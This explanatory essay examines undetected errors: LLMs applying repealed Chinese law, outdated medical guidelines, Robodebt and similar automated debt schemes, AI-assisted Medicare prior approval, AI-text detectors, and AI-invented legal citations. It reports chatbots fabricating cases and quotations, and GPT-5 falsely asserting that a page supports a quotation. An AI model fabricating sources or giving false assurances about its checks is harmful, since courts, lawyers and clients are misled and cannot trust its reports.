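Even when every date is on file, someone has to decide which one determines the law that applies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, studied this using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts had decided half of the cases under the new Civil Code and half under the statutes it replaced. Nine models were given the facts and the plaintiff's claim, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied.

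A model's score for a case is the number of provisions it cites in the same version as the court, divided by the number of different provisions that either of them cites. If both cite the same three provisions but the model has the wrong version of one, it scores two-thirds. Each model answered 100 cases of each kind in each of four runs.

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 82% on the new law and 1.4% on the old. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The gap is smaller in newer models but has not closed. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest reasoning effort setting, scored 72% on the new law and 32% on the old.

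Huang and colleagues give the example of a guarantee made in 2016 and disputed in court in 2023. Suppose a man guaranteed a friend's loan in a contract that did not specify the type of guarantee. Under the old law, which still applies to his 2016 guarantee, the lender could demand the money from him straight away. Under the Civil Code, the lender would normally have to pursue the friend first. If a model applied the Code, its answer would wrongly imply that the man can wait.

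The models do not seem to fail mainly because they don't know the old law. They scored 88% to 100% on 50 questions asking which statute a provision came from, and above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies when. Telling them to consider the timing of events and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 14% to 47%, and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42%.

Huang and colleagues tested these reminders only on old-law cases, so it is unclear how many new-law cases the models would get wrong with them. Improving performance on old-law cases may well reduce it on new-law cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol used a little reasoning instead of none, its score rose from 12% to 41% on the old law but fell from 79% to 69% on the new.

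A date filter would not solve every case either. Suppose two firms signed a contract in 2019 for deliveries until 2022, and they disagree about the last delivery. The Civil Code applies to that dispute, although the contract is older than the Code, so a filter based on the signing date would retrieve the wrong law. Some exceptions also apply the new law to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old one, so someone has to understand the dispute before choosing the date.

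### Why old advice still looks right

An outdated answer passes most of the checks that expose an invented one. The statute exists, the quotation is accurate, a textbook on the shelf contains the same rule, and an older colleague who learned the rule as a student will confirm it. These sources seem independent, but they all rely on the version that has since changed.

Old test questions can reward outdated answers. Suppose a hospital tests chatbots with 1,000 questions about treatments, using answers doctors wrote five and a half years ago. If medical answers age like systematic reviews, half of the answer key is now out of date. A chatbot with fully current knowledge would score 50%, while one that still gave the original answers would score 100%. Test makers can avoid this by dropping questions whose answers have changed, but then the test can't detect outdated knowledge. Prior and colleagues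 point out that a well-known set of German legal questions has this limitation, because its makers removed questions that cited amended statutes.

Advice on babies' sleeping position shows how long a recommendation can last after evidence emerges against it. For decades, many doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. By 1970, published studies suggested that this increased the risk of sudden infant death, but the American Academy of Pediatrics did not advise against it until 1992, some twenty years later. About 70% of US babies slept on their fronts that year. By 1996, after a national campaign, about a quarter did.

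A grandmother in 1992 could truthfully say that her own children had slept on their fronts and been fine, because sudden infant death was rare even among babies who slept that way. She could not have learned from her own experience that the older advice to put babies on their fronts was wrong. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 1992 advice also went out of date, because it accepted side sleeping, which the Academy stopped recommending in 2005.

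The changes that Guan and colleagues collected include a more recent reversal in a Spanish guideline on rectal cancer. The 2021 edition did not formally recommend avoiding surgery when the tumour had apparently disappeared after initial treatment, and reserved careful monitoring for trials and selected patients. The 2025 edition recommends offering monitoring as an option, because its results are comparable to those of surgery. A patient who gets the 2021 answer today may have a major operation without hearing of the alternative, and if the operation succeeds, he will have no reason to question the advice.

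### Living guidelines and expiry dates

Researchers can also try to keep the source itself current. They update a living systematic review continually as new studies appear. Similarly, a living guideline lets a committee revise a single recommendation without waiting years for a new edition of the whole document.

Keeping a review up to date takes a lot of work. When Hair and colleagues repeated a search on animal models of nerve pain after three years, they found 11,000 new publications to screen. Software can run such searches every week and sort the results, but people still have to extract and interpret the details. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found that 63% of 8,141 Cochrane reviews of treatments had never been updated, though some were presumably too new to need it. For the rest, the median time to an update was 57 months. By the decay formula, about 45%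 of reviews are out of date by then.

Updates to systematic reviews can take years, even when new trials appear soon after publication. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a median time to update of 35 months overall and 25 months for the 15 reviews where new trials appeared within a year of publication.

Regularly checking whether a review needs an update takes less work. Ahmadzai and colleagues did this for 24 US reviews by searching about ten journals for each, asking experts and looking for safety alerts. Only 2 were a high priority for updating, while 5 were medium and 17 were low. Age alone was a poor guide to which reviews needed updating, since the two high-priority reviews rested on literature searches that were 29 and 54 months old, while the search for one medium-priority review was 62 months old.

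This is a weakness of expiry dates, which treat all advice of the same age alike. They are simple to set, however. If a clinic is willing to let a share *s* of its advice sheets go out of date before anyone checks them, it should recheck each one after

*h* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)) years

If *s* is 10%, that is about 10 months when *h* is 5.5 years and less than 6 months when *h* is 3 years. Nine out of ten sheets will still be current when staff recheck them, so a busy clinic may be tempted to renew them all without checking. In law, an expiry date can be exact because a new statute normally specifies the day it takes effect. If the population has changed, a recheck helps only if someone looks at recent data as well as the rule.

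Neither remedy reaches the copies. After a committee revises its guideline, the old version remains in printed leaflets, on other websites and in the training data of chatbots. More frequent revisions produce more outdated copies. (Some developers have a second AI model check whether a document is current before the first one relies on it.)

### Nobody recalls old advice

Suppose that in 2023 the Korean woman asked a chatbot about her weight, and it correctly told her that she was not obese. The guideline changed a year later, but she still believes the old answer. Nobody will write to her to correct it, whereas a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake can look up who owns the affected cars and write to them.

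To recall an answer, someone would have to keep a record of it and of the rule behind it, notice when that rule changed, and reach the person while she could still act. A chatbot's developer may have the saved conversation and her email address, but the conversation may not mention the guideline, her waist measurement or even her country. The change also doesn't count as anyone's mistake, so it will not appear in an incident report. Each chain of correction described earlier begins with an error that did harm, but this answer was correct when the chatbot gave it and becomes an error only if she relies on it now.

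After 18 months, the advice service that gives 2,000 answers a week, 1% of them wrong, has given 156,000 answers and made 1,560 errors. If its correct answers go out of date at the same rate as systematic reviews, about 9% of them, or nearly 14,000, are out of date by then. Most of those may no longer matter, because the client acted on the advice while it was still correct or never acted at all. The service cannot tell which clients still rely on outdated answers, and warning everyone who received one would alarm many people needlessly.

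Lawyers have a similar reason for not writing to every former client whenever a statute changes. They can at least put the rule and its date in the original letter, and a chatbot can do the same. If the woman's answer had begun "under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity", she would have known what to look up before relying on it again.

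## Official decisions that the affected person has to disprove

A decision from a public authority usually takes effect unless the person it affects objects. Suppose a welfare office writes to tell a woman that she owes A$3,000 and has 28 days to dispute the debt. If she doesn't reply, the office treats her silence as acceptance and starts to collect. To avoid paying, she has to realise that the decision is wrong, find records that prove it and object before the deadline.

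Imagine that the office sends 10,000 of these letters and every one is wrong. If 60% of the recipients realise this, half of those still have their payslips, 40% of those object in time, and 80% of the objections succeed, the number of cancelled debts is

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 960

A manager who took silence as agreement would think that more than 90% of the letters were right. This is another case of selective labels, because someone reviews a decision only if the recipient objects.

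Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it. Here the woman has to disprove it, and she may have to do so by showing that she earned nothing in certain fortnights. Her employer gave her a payslip for each fortnight she worked, but nobody issues a document for a fortnight without earnings.

A successful appeal also cancels only one debt. Unless someone at the office finds out why that debt was wrong and fixes the cause, the next 10,000 letters will contain the same mistake.

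### Half a year's wages spread over a whole year

Australia's government collected debts in this way under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office has their income for the year. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) explains that the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the period in question, then automatically compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two didn't match, the government could issue the recipient a debt.

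Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and earns nothing for the other 13. He claims benefits only while he is out of work, and correctly reports no income. His average over the year is

(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

In an invented benefit system, a man gets A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce his benefit by A$450, so he appears to have been overpaid by that amount in each of 13 fortnights. He receives a demand for A$5,850 but owes nothing.

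Averaging gives the right answer if earnings are steady. But an expert report for the later public inquiry, summarised by its author in The Conversation, found that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Averaging could also have missed some real overpayments, but people usually earn less while on benefits than while off them, so the errors tended to disadvantage them.

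The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old. If they didn't respond, the department kept the average. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that the official in charge of internal reviews told the inquiry staff used averaging after two failed attempts to contact someone, which she considered a last resort. The inquiry's lawyer replied that the department had other ways to get the information.

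The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. A lawyer could easily have cost more. Several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

### Rulings that stayed private

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would not be legal. The first pilot started in 2015. Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members began ruling in their favour in 2016. In 431 cases, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114, it accepted averaging.

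The 114 decisions are weaker support for the scheme than they look, because they were made without considering the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, considered those provisions in March 2017 and concluded that the method was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year.

The rulings on both sides of the argument total 545, or about one for every 700 people who paid. The tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could have appealed to the second tier, where the case and any findings would have become public. It never appealed against Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed. The inquiry found that the department instead "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

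Therefore, when a recipient won, other people with identical debts could not cite the ruling or even find out that it existed. Each new appellant had to discover the flaw in the method again.

Carney's appointment ended in September 2017, and in 2018 he published his argument in a journal. His article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, to ask a law firm for advice. In its draft of August 2018, the firm also found that averaging was not permitted, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

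Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019. She had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit, so her case closely resembled the example above. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful, and in November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averages. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

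### What officials knew

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, then investigated how this had happened. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, first published in July 2023, found that averaging as the government had used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. Much of what would have revealed this was hidden only from some people:

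| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight | Employers, and recipients with payslips | The Department of Human Services |
| Legal advice from 2014 | The Department of Social Services | The public |
| Tribunal rulings from 2016 | The Department of Human Services, which was a party to the cases | The public and other recipients |
| Draft legal advice from 2018 | The Department of Social Services | The public |

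Only the fortnightly earnings were missing from the government's files, and officials could have asked for them. The other three rows describe warnings the government had received.

The head of internal reviews had read neither the 2014 advice nor the 2017 ruling that robodebts could not be legally enforced, though both were on file. She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though her staff had other work. Even without reading them all, the branch needed a way to find the few decisions that called the whole method into question.

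Other officials concealed the problem. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that Australia's anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while a cabinet submission was being prepared. The other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, and held the departments responsible for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading.

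Mulgan adds that lawyers who led in-house legal teams did not pass on their staff's doubts, and that a culture hostile to bad news discouraged people from reporting problems. Senior staff also used complaints to reinforce their positive account of the scheme. Better detection would not have been enough, because the failure came after people had seen the harm, traced it and reported it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. Several would link individual appeals to the rule behind the disputed decisions, for example through a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials' attention and the publication of first-tier decisions that affect welfare policy. The Commission also recommended that government tell the public when it automates decisions and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. An expert who had seen the averaging formula could have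 spotted the mistake before anyone appealed.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Two other governments made similar mistakes, and people exposed them in different ways.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS, Michigan | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to prove | Their earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years later | That they had not committed fraud, usually within ten days | That they had paid all their childcare costs |
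| How long it took to stop | About four and a half years from the first pilot | About two years | Most of a decade |
| What exposed it | A test case in court, after years of unpublished rulings | Lawyers for claimants, lawsuits and the state's own recheck | Parents and their lawyer, an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament |

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS computer system in October 2013. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. In some cases it spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's wages. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many people had stopped claiming long before and never saw the questionnaire in their online account. If a claimant didn't reply, the system found them guilty of fraud and demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state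 could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan later rechecked about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% were wrong. Among findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The state could calculate these rates because it also reopened the cases of people who had never appealed. Counting only successful appeals would have missed everyone who had not seen the message.

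Dutch law required parents who received childcare benefits to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not document all of their share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 might have had to repay all of it because a €200 receipt was missing. Officials treated many parents as fraudsters and used a risk model in which lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score. When some parents asked for their files, the authority gave them pages that were almost entirely blacked out, so these parents could not tell what they were supposed to disprove.

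Australia's tribunal mostly ruled against averaging, but the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. Parents who appealed before then usually lost, and each loss made the rule look sounder. The national ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of a group of parents in 2017, but a few persistent journalists and members of parliament brought the wider scandal to light. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

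### Prior approval in Medicare

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in six states. It covers about a dozen types of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask in advance whether Medicare will pay. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, Medicare holds the claim for review before paying, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Private companies review both the requests and the claims with the help of AI.

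The official rules include several protections. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises a decision on most requests within 72 hours and requires a human clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request with more evidence as often as they like, and they can discuss it with a clinician at the company.

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that refuses a request may receive a share of the savings, but gets nothing for it if a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies that are inaccurate or slow.

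Doctors and patients can appeal against a denied claim but not against a refused request, according to Noridian's *WISeR Connection* (2026), a newsletter from a Medicare contractor. This makes appeals a weaker protection than they sound. Before anyone can appeal, the doctor has to provide the treatment without approval, submit a claim and have it denied, according to Cohere Health's *Medicare Novitas what happens after submission*, a help page from the company that reviews requests in Texas.

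Many patients won't want to risk the bill. If a woman with back pain goes without the injection and her doctor doesn't resubmit the request, there is no claim to appeal, and the company can keep its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

The penalty for inaccuracy may be too small to make up for this. The digital rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records about the pilot, reported in September 2026 that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In an invented example, a company earns $200 per refusal and correctly refuses 900 requests, for $180,000. A less careful company refuses the same 900 and another 100 that it should have approved, and doctors get 10 of those reversed. It earns $198,000 before the penalty. A 5% cut leaves it with $188,100, more than the accurate company, and a 10% cut with $178,200, slightly less. (CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company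 from the pilot.)

The published figures on refusals are incomplete. EFF's records show that two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. The other 16% were not approved. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) reports that the private insurers in Medicare Advantage denied 12% of requests in 2025, but they cover a much wider range of services.

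None of these rates measures how many refusals were wrong, and appeal results would help only a little. In recent years, patients and doctors have appealed against about one in ten Medicare Advantage denials and won about four in five of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate is weak evidence about the other nine in ten.

CMS noticed some problems quickly. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In their replies, two companies blamed a rushed start, and one of those said its problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that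 any patient lost necessary care.

CMS defends the pilot by saying that it does not change what Medicare covers, and that the chosen treatments have a history of fraud, waste and inappropriate use. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients, and a patient who has one may never learn that she didn't need it. CMS's official notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), also cites evidence that earlier prior approval programmes significantly reduced spending on the services they covered.

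Spending alone cannot show whether refusals were right, because right and wrong refusals both reduce it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the six pilot states relative to the rest of the country, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the study's two researchers, said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". To find out, someone would have to review the records of a random sample of refused patients, including those who never appealed, and follow what happened to them.

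### Students accused of using AI

When a university suspects a student of using AI to write an essay, she may have to prove that she wrote it herself. If a student copies from a book, the lecturer can compare the two passages. An AI-written essay usually has no original, so the evidence may be little more than a percentage from a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The student cannot check the percentage, and nothing in the essay can prove that she wrote it.

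Drafts and an edit history may help a student accused of using AI to write an essay. But a student who wrote the essay in one sitting may have neither, and a cheat can create a convincing edit history by retyping a chatbot's answer slowly. Australia's ABC reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had asked some students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories. The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

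AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The same year, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61%. Newer detectors can be much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector almost never wrongly flagged longer human-written passages. These results may not hold for later chatbots, or for essays that a student wrote and then corrected with an AI grammar tool.

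Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when a detector checks many essays. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays, 2,000 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,600 essays correctly and 180 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value). A disciplinary panel cannot tell from the score which of the flagged students are the 180 innocent ones, though it might find the 90% figure convincing.

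A second flag from the same detector probably adds little evidence, though the panel may take it as confirmation. If false flags were independent, an honest student would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting two in a row. They probably aren't independent, because a detector responds to style, and someone whose plain, regular sentences triggered it once may well trigger it again. The panel would learn more by asking the student to explain her argument and sources in person, although a nervous student may do badly at that too, and one who used AI may have studied the essay beforehand.

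## What courts catch and what they miss

A judge who doubts a citation can look it up, whereas a university panel has no original to compare with a suspicious essay. Courts publish their decisions under reference numbers, so the reference for a case that a chatbot invented matches no case or a different one. The opposing lawyer has a reason to check, because an invented case discredits the side that cited it. A judge who objects may say so in a written decision, which anyone can find and count.

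Few other AI errors meet all three conditions. Invented citations are therefore the most visible AI errors in law, but they may not be the most common or the most harmful. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects cases of invented citations, told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who cite fake cases still win because their argument was sound (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

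### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started his AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented. With a few exceptions, he leaves out cases where one side merely accused the other. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

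Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. These figures do not show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Outdated law hardly appears. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough totals of 1,500 for invented cases, just over 30 for outdated advice and just over 15 for repealed laws.

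### Did cases rise or fall in 2026?

Reports based on the same database disagree about whether the problem is accelerating. Legal Reader says it is, because there were 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters. Robert gives the quarterly figures as 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

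Both reports can be right, because one compares 2026 with 2025 and the other compares quarters within 2026. Even after the decline, the third quarter had more cases than an average quarter of 2025. Subtracting 2026's 1,390 cases from the total leaves 944 for all earlier years combined, so 2025 averaged at most 236 a quarter.

The recent figures will also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. His list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions date from before October. The drop from 435 to 376 may therefore shrink. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so the third-quarter figure partly reflects how people were using AI in the spring or earlier.

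Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson are less optimistic in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of them. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best models from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

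The documents contained about 11 citations on average. If errors are independent, 13% of such documents would contain at least one false citation at the lower rate, and 53% at the higher rate. The experiment provides little evidence about the models people were using by mid-2026, so Charlotin may be right about those, but it shows that a newer model is not always safer. Liu and colleagues also say that filings with false citations are growing steadily, but their chart shows a cumulative total, which can only go up.

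### Why the database cannot give an error rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023. The resulting ratio, about one in 42,000, is not an error rate, because the 40 million include cases where nobody used AI and the 955 include only errors that a court wrote about. As with the hospitals' incident reports, a low count can mean few errors or poor detection.

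The number of AI-assisted filings is also hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

No one knows how much false material courts overlook. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, believes thousands of cases may be escaping notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026). That is a guess, but some decisions support it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained anything invented. Charlotin's checking software found at least two fabrications and several misdescriptions in it.

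Charlotin himself does not consider invented citations a major problem and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but a list of the cases that courts noticed is not enough to tell.

### Four kinds of error

Some errors in a legal filing take much more work to find than others:

| Error | What someone has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for its reference |
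| The quotation is false | Open the decision and search for the words |
| The case is real but the filing misdescribes it | Read the decision and compare it with the claim |
| The case is real but no longer good law | Search later decisions and statutes |

The first search takes seconds. A misdescribed case is harder to catch because its citation is correct and its subject may be too. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes a check in KeyCite, a paid service that shows how later courts have treated a decision.

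If a later court has overruled a case, nothing in the original decision will reveal it. A lawyer who subscribes to KeyCite may see a warning immediately, so for her an overruled case can be easier to find than a misdescribed one. Someone without a subscription may have to search years of later decisions. (A filing that omits a binding case altogether is harder still to check, as with other errors of omission.)

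The count for outdated law is probably low more because courts miss the mistake than because chatbots rarely make it. In the tests of German and Chinese law, models often applied the wrong version of a statute. But those tests concentrated on law that had changed, so the mistake will be less common in ordinary filings.

Large firms make these errors too. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors. Some were false passages attributed to real cases, and the firm described others as clerical, according to Blaze News, which cites the New York Times. Confirming that the cases existed would not have exposed the false passages. The firm could presumably afford any legal database, so lack of access is an unlikely explanation.

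Correcting the visible part of an error can make the rest harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. In Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill AI.

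A lawyer in Louisiana used AI both to draft a filing and to correct it. After his law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in the filing.

Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that by February 2026 a US federal appeals court had noticed that the problem often took the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If lawyers now remove the invented cases but miss these subtler errors, Charlotin's count could fall without filings becoming more reliable to the same degree.

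### Where automated checkers stop working

Tools sold to lawyers don't fully solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a 2025 finding by Varun Magesh and colleagues that legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested whether AI can at least find false citations in text someone else wrote.

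Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added model-written summaries of cases. They let AI agents search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US decisions. On the 390 test excerpts, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false material, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found less of the false material (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

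GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Many official page numbers are available only in paid databases. The test also included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% of them false, and GPT-5 called 25.0% false. A better model may be less likely to treat a missing record as proof that a citation was invented, but it still cannot check a decision without access to it.

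The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, but GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the access problem by giving the models the text of the cited page. The test began with about 2,000 genuine citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma replaced some with citations to a different case, changed only the page number in others, and then asked the models whether the text supported the claim. The table shows three of the 14 model configurations.

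| Model | Wrong case caught, briefs | Wrong page caught, briefs | Wrong page caught, opinions | Genuine citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 59.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 56.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 36.5% | 5.4% |

If a brief has 50 citations and two of them point to a page that does not support the claim, GPT-5.4 would typically catch one or two of the errors and wrongly flag about seven other citations. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would save a lot of reading but would sometimes miss an error.

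The models often accepted a page because it came from the right dispute. In one example, GPT-5 checked a quotation about reading statements in context against a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. It accepted the page and wrote that the page made the point explicitly. About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with a similar false assurance. In 92% of the misses where the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these misses.

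Telling the models to check for the exact support made them catch more errors but also flag more genuine citations. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages, up from 59.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 13.1% to 19.5%.

A wrong page number may be only a typo, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a misdescribed case. Legal analysts also disagreed with some of the test's labels, and a few of the apparent misses may have been correct answers. Neither benchmark tested whether models detect that a case is no longer good law. CourtListener does not contain that information, and Verma left the question out.

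### When the other side does not look

Courts rely on each side to check the other's work, but sometimes neither does. In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, one lawyer cited two cases that AI had invented. The opposing firm did not notice and repeated both in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge then signed, according to the Los Angeles Times. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, another California case, the opposing lawyers apparently learned of the fake citations only when the court raised them. The court therefore declined to award them sanctions.

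In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the judge missed the problem too. A trial court in Georgia refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and judges often sign orders that one side has written. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and three judges vacated the order in June 2025. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the trial court's order as apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone who relied on citations that AI seems to have invented.

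If the wife had not appealed, the order would have remained in force. Later readers would also have had more reason to trust the fake cases in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief. Similarly, an invitation to an eye screening made a false diabetes diagnosis look real.

Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases over two months in autumn 2025, after using AI to write or proofread them. One case involved a petition to release a man from jail. Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, says her supervisor refused to let her report the mistakes immediately (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*).

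If that is true, people in the office knew about the errors before the court did. But Maxwell made the claim while arguing against sanctions, and the district attorney's office did not immediately respond to questions about it. She still cannot say for certain which mistakes were hers. In August 2026, most of a year after the filings, an appeals court appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney.

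### Contracts, wills and private advice

A judge had the text in all these cases, but most contracts never reach a judge. Suppose a small company in California asks a chatbot for an employment contract, and the chatbot includes a clause that bans an engineer from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves. The clause is void under California law, but the engineer believes it and turns down a better job. The contract cites no cases, so there is no citation to check, and she has no reason to dispute a clause she thinks is valid.

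If 1,000 contracts contain the same clause, perhaps 50 lead to a dispute, and 45 of those settle privately while 5 reach a judge. Even those 5 would probably not enter Charlotin's database, because the judge can rule that the clause is void without asking who wrote it.

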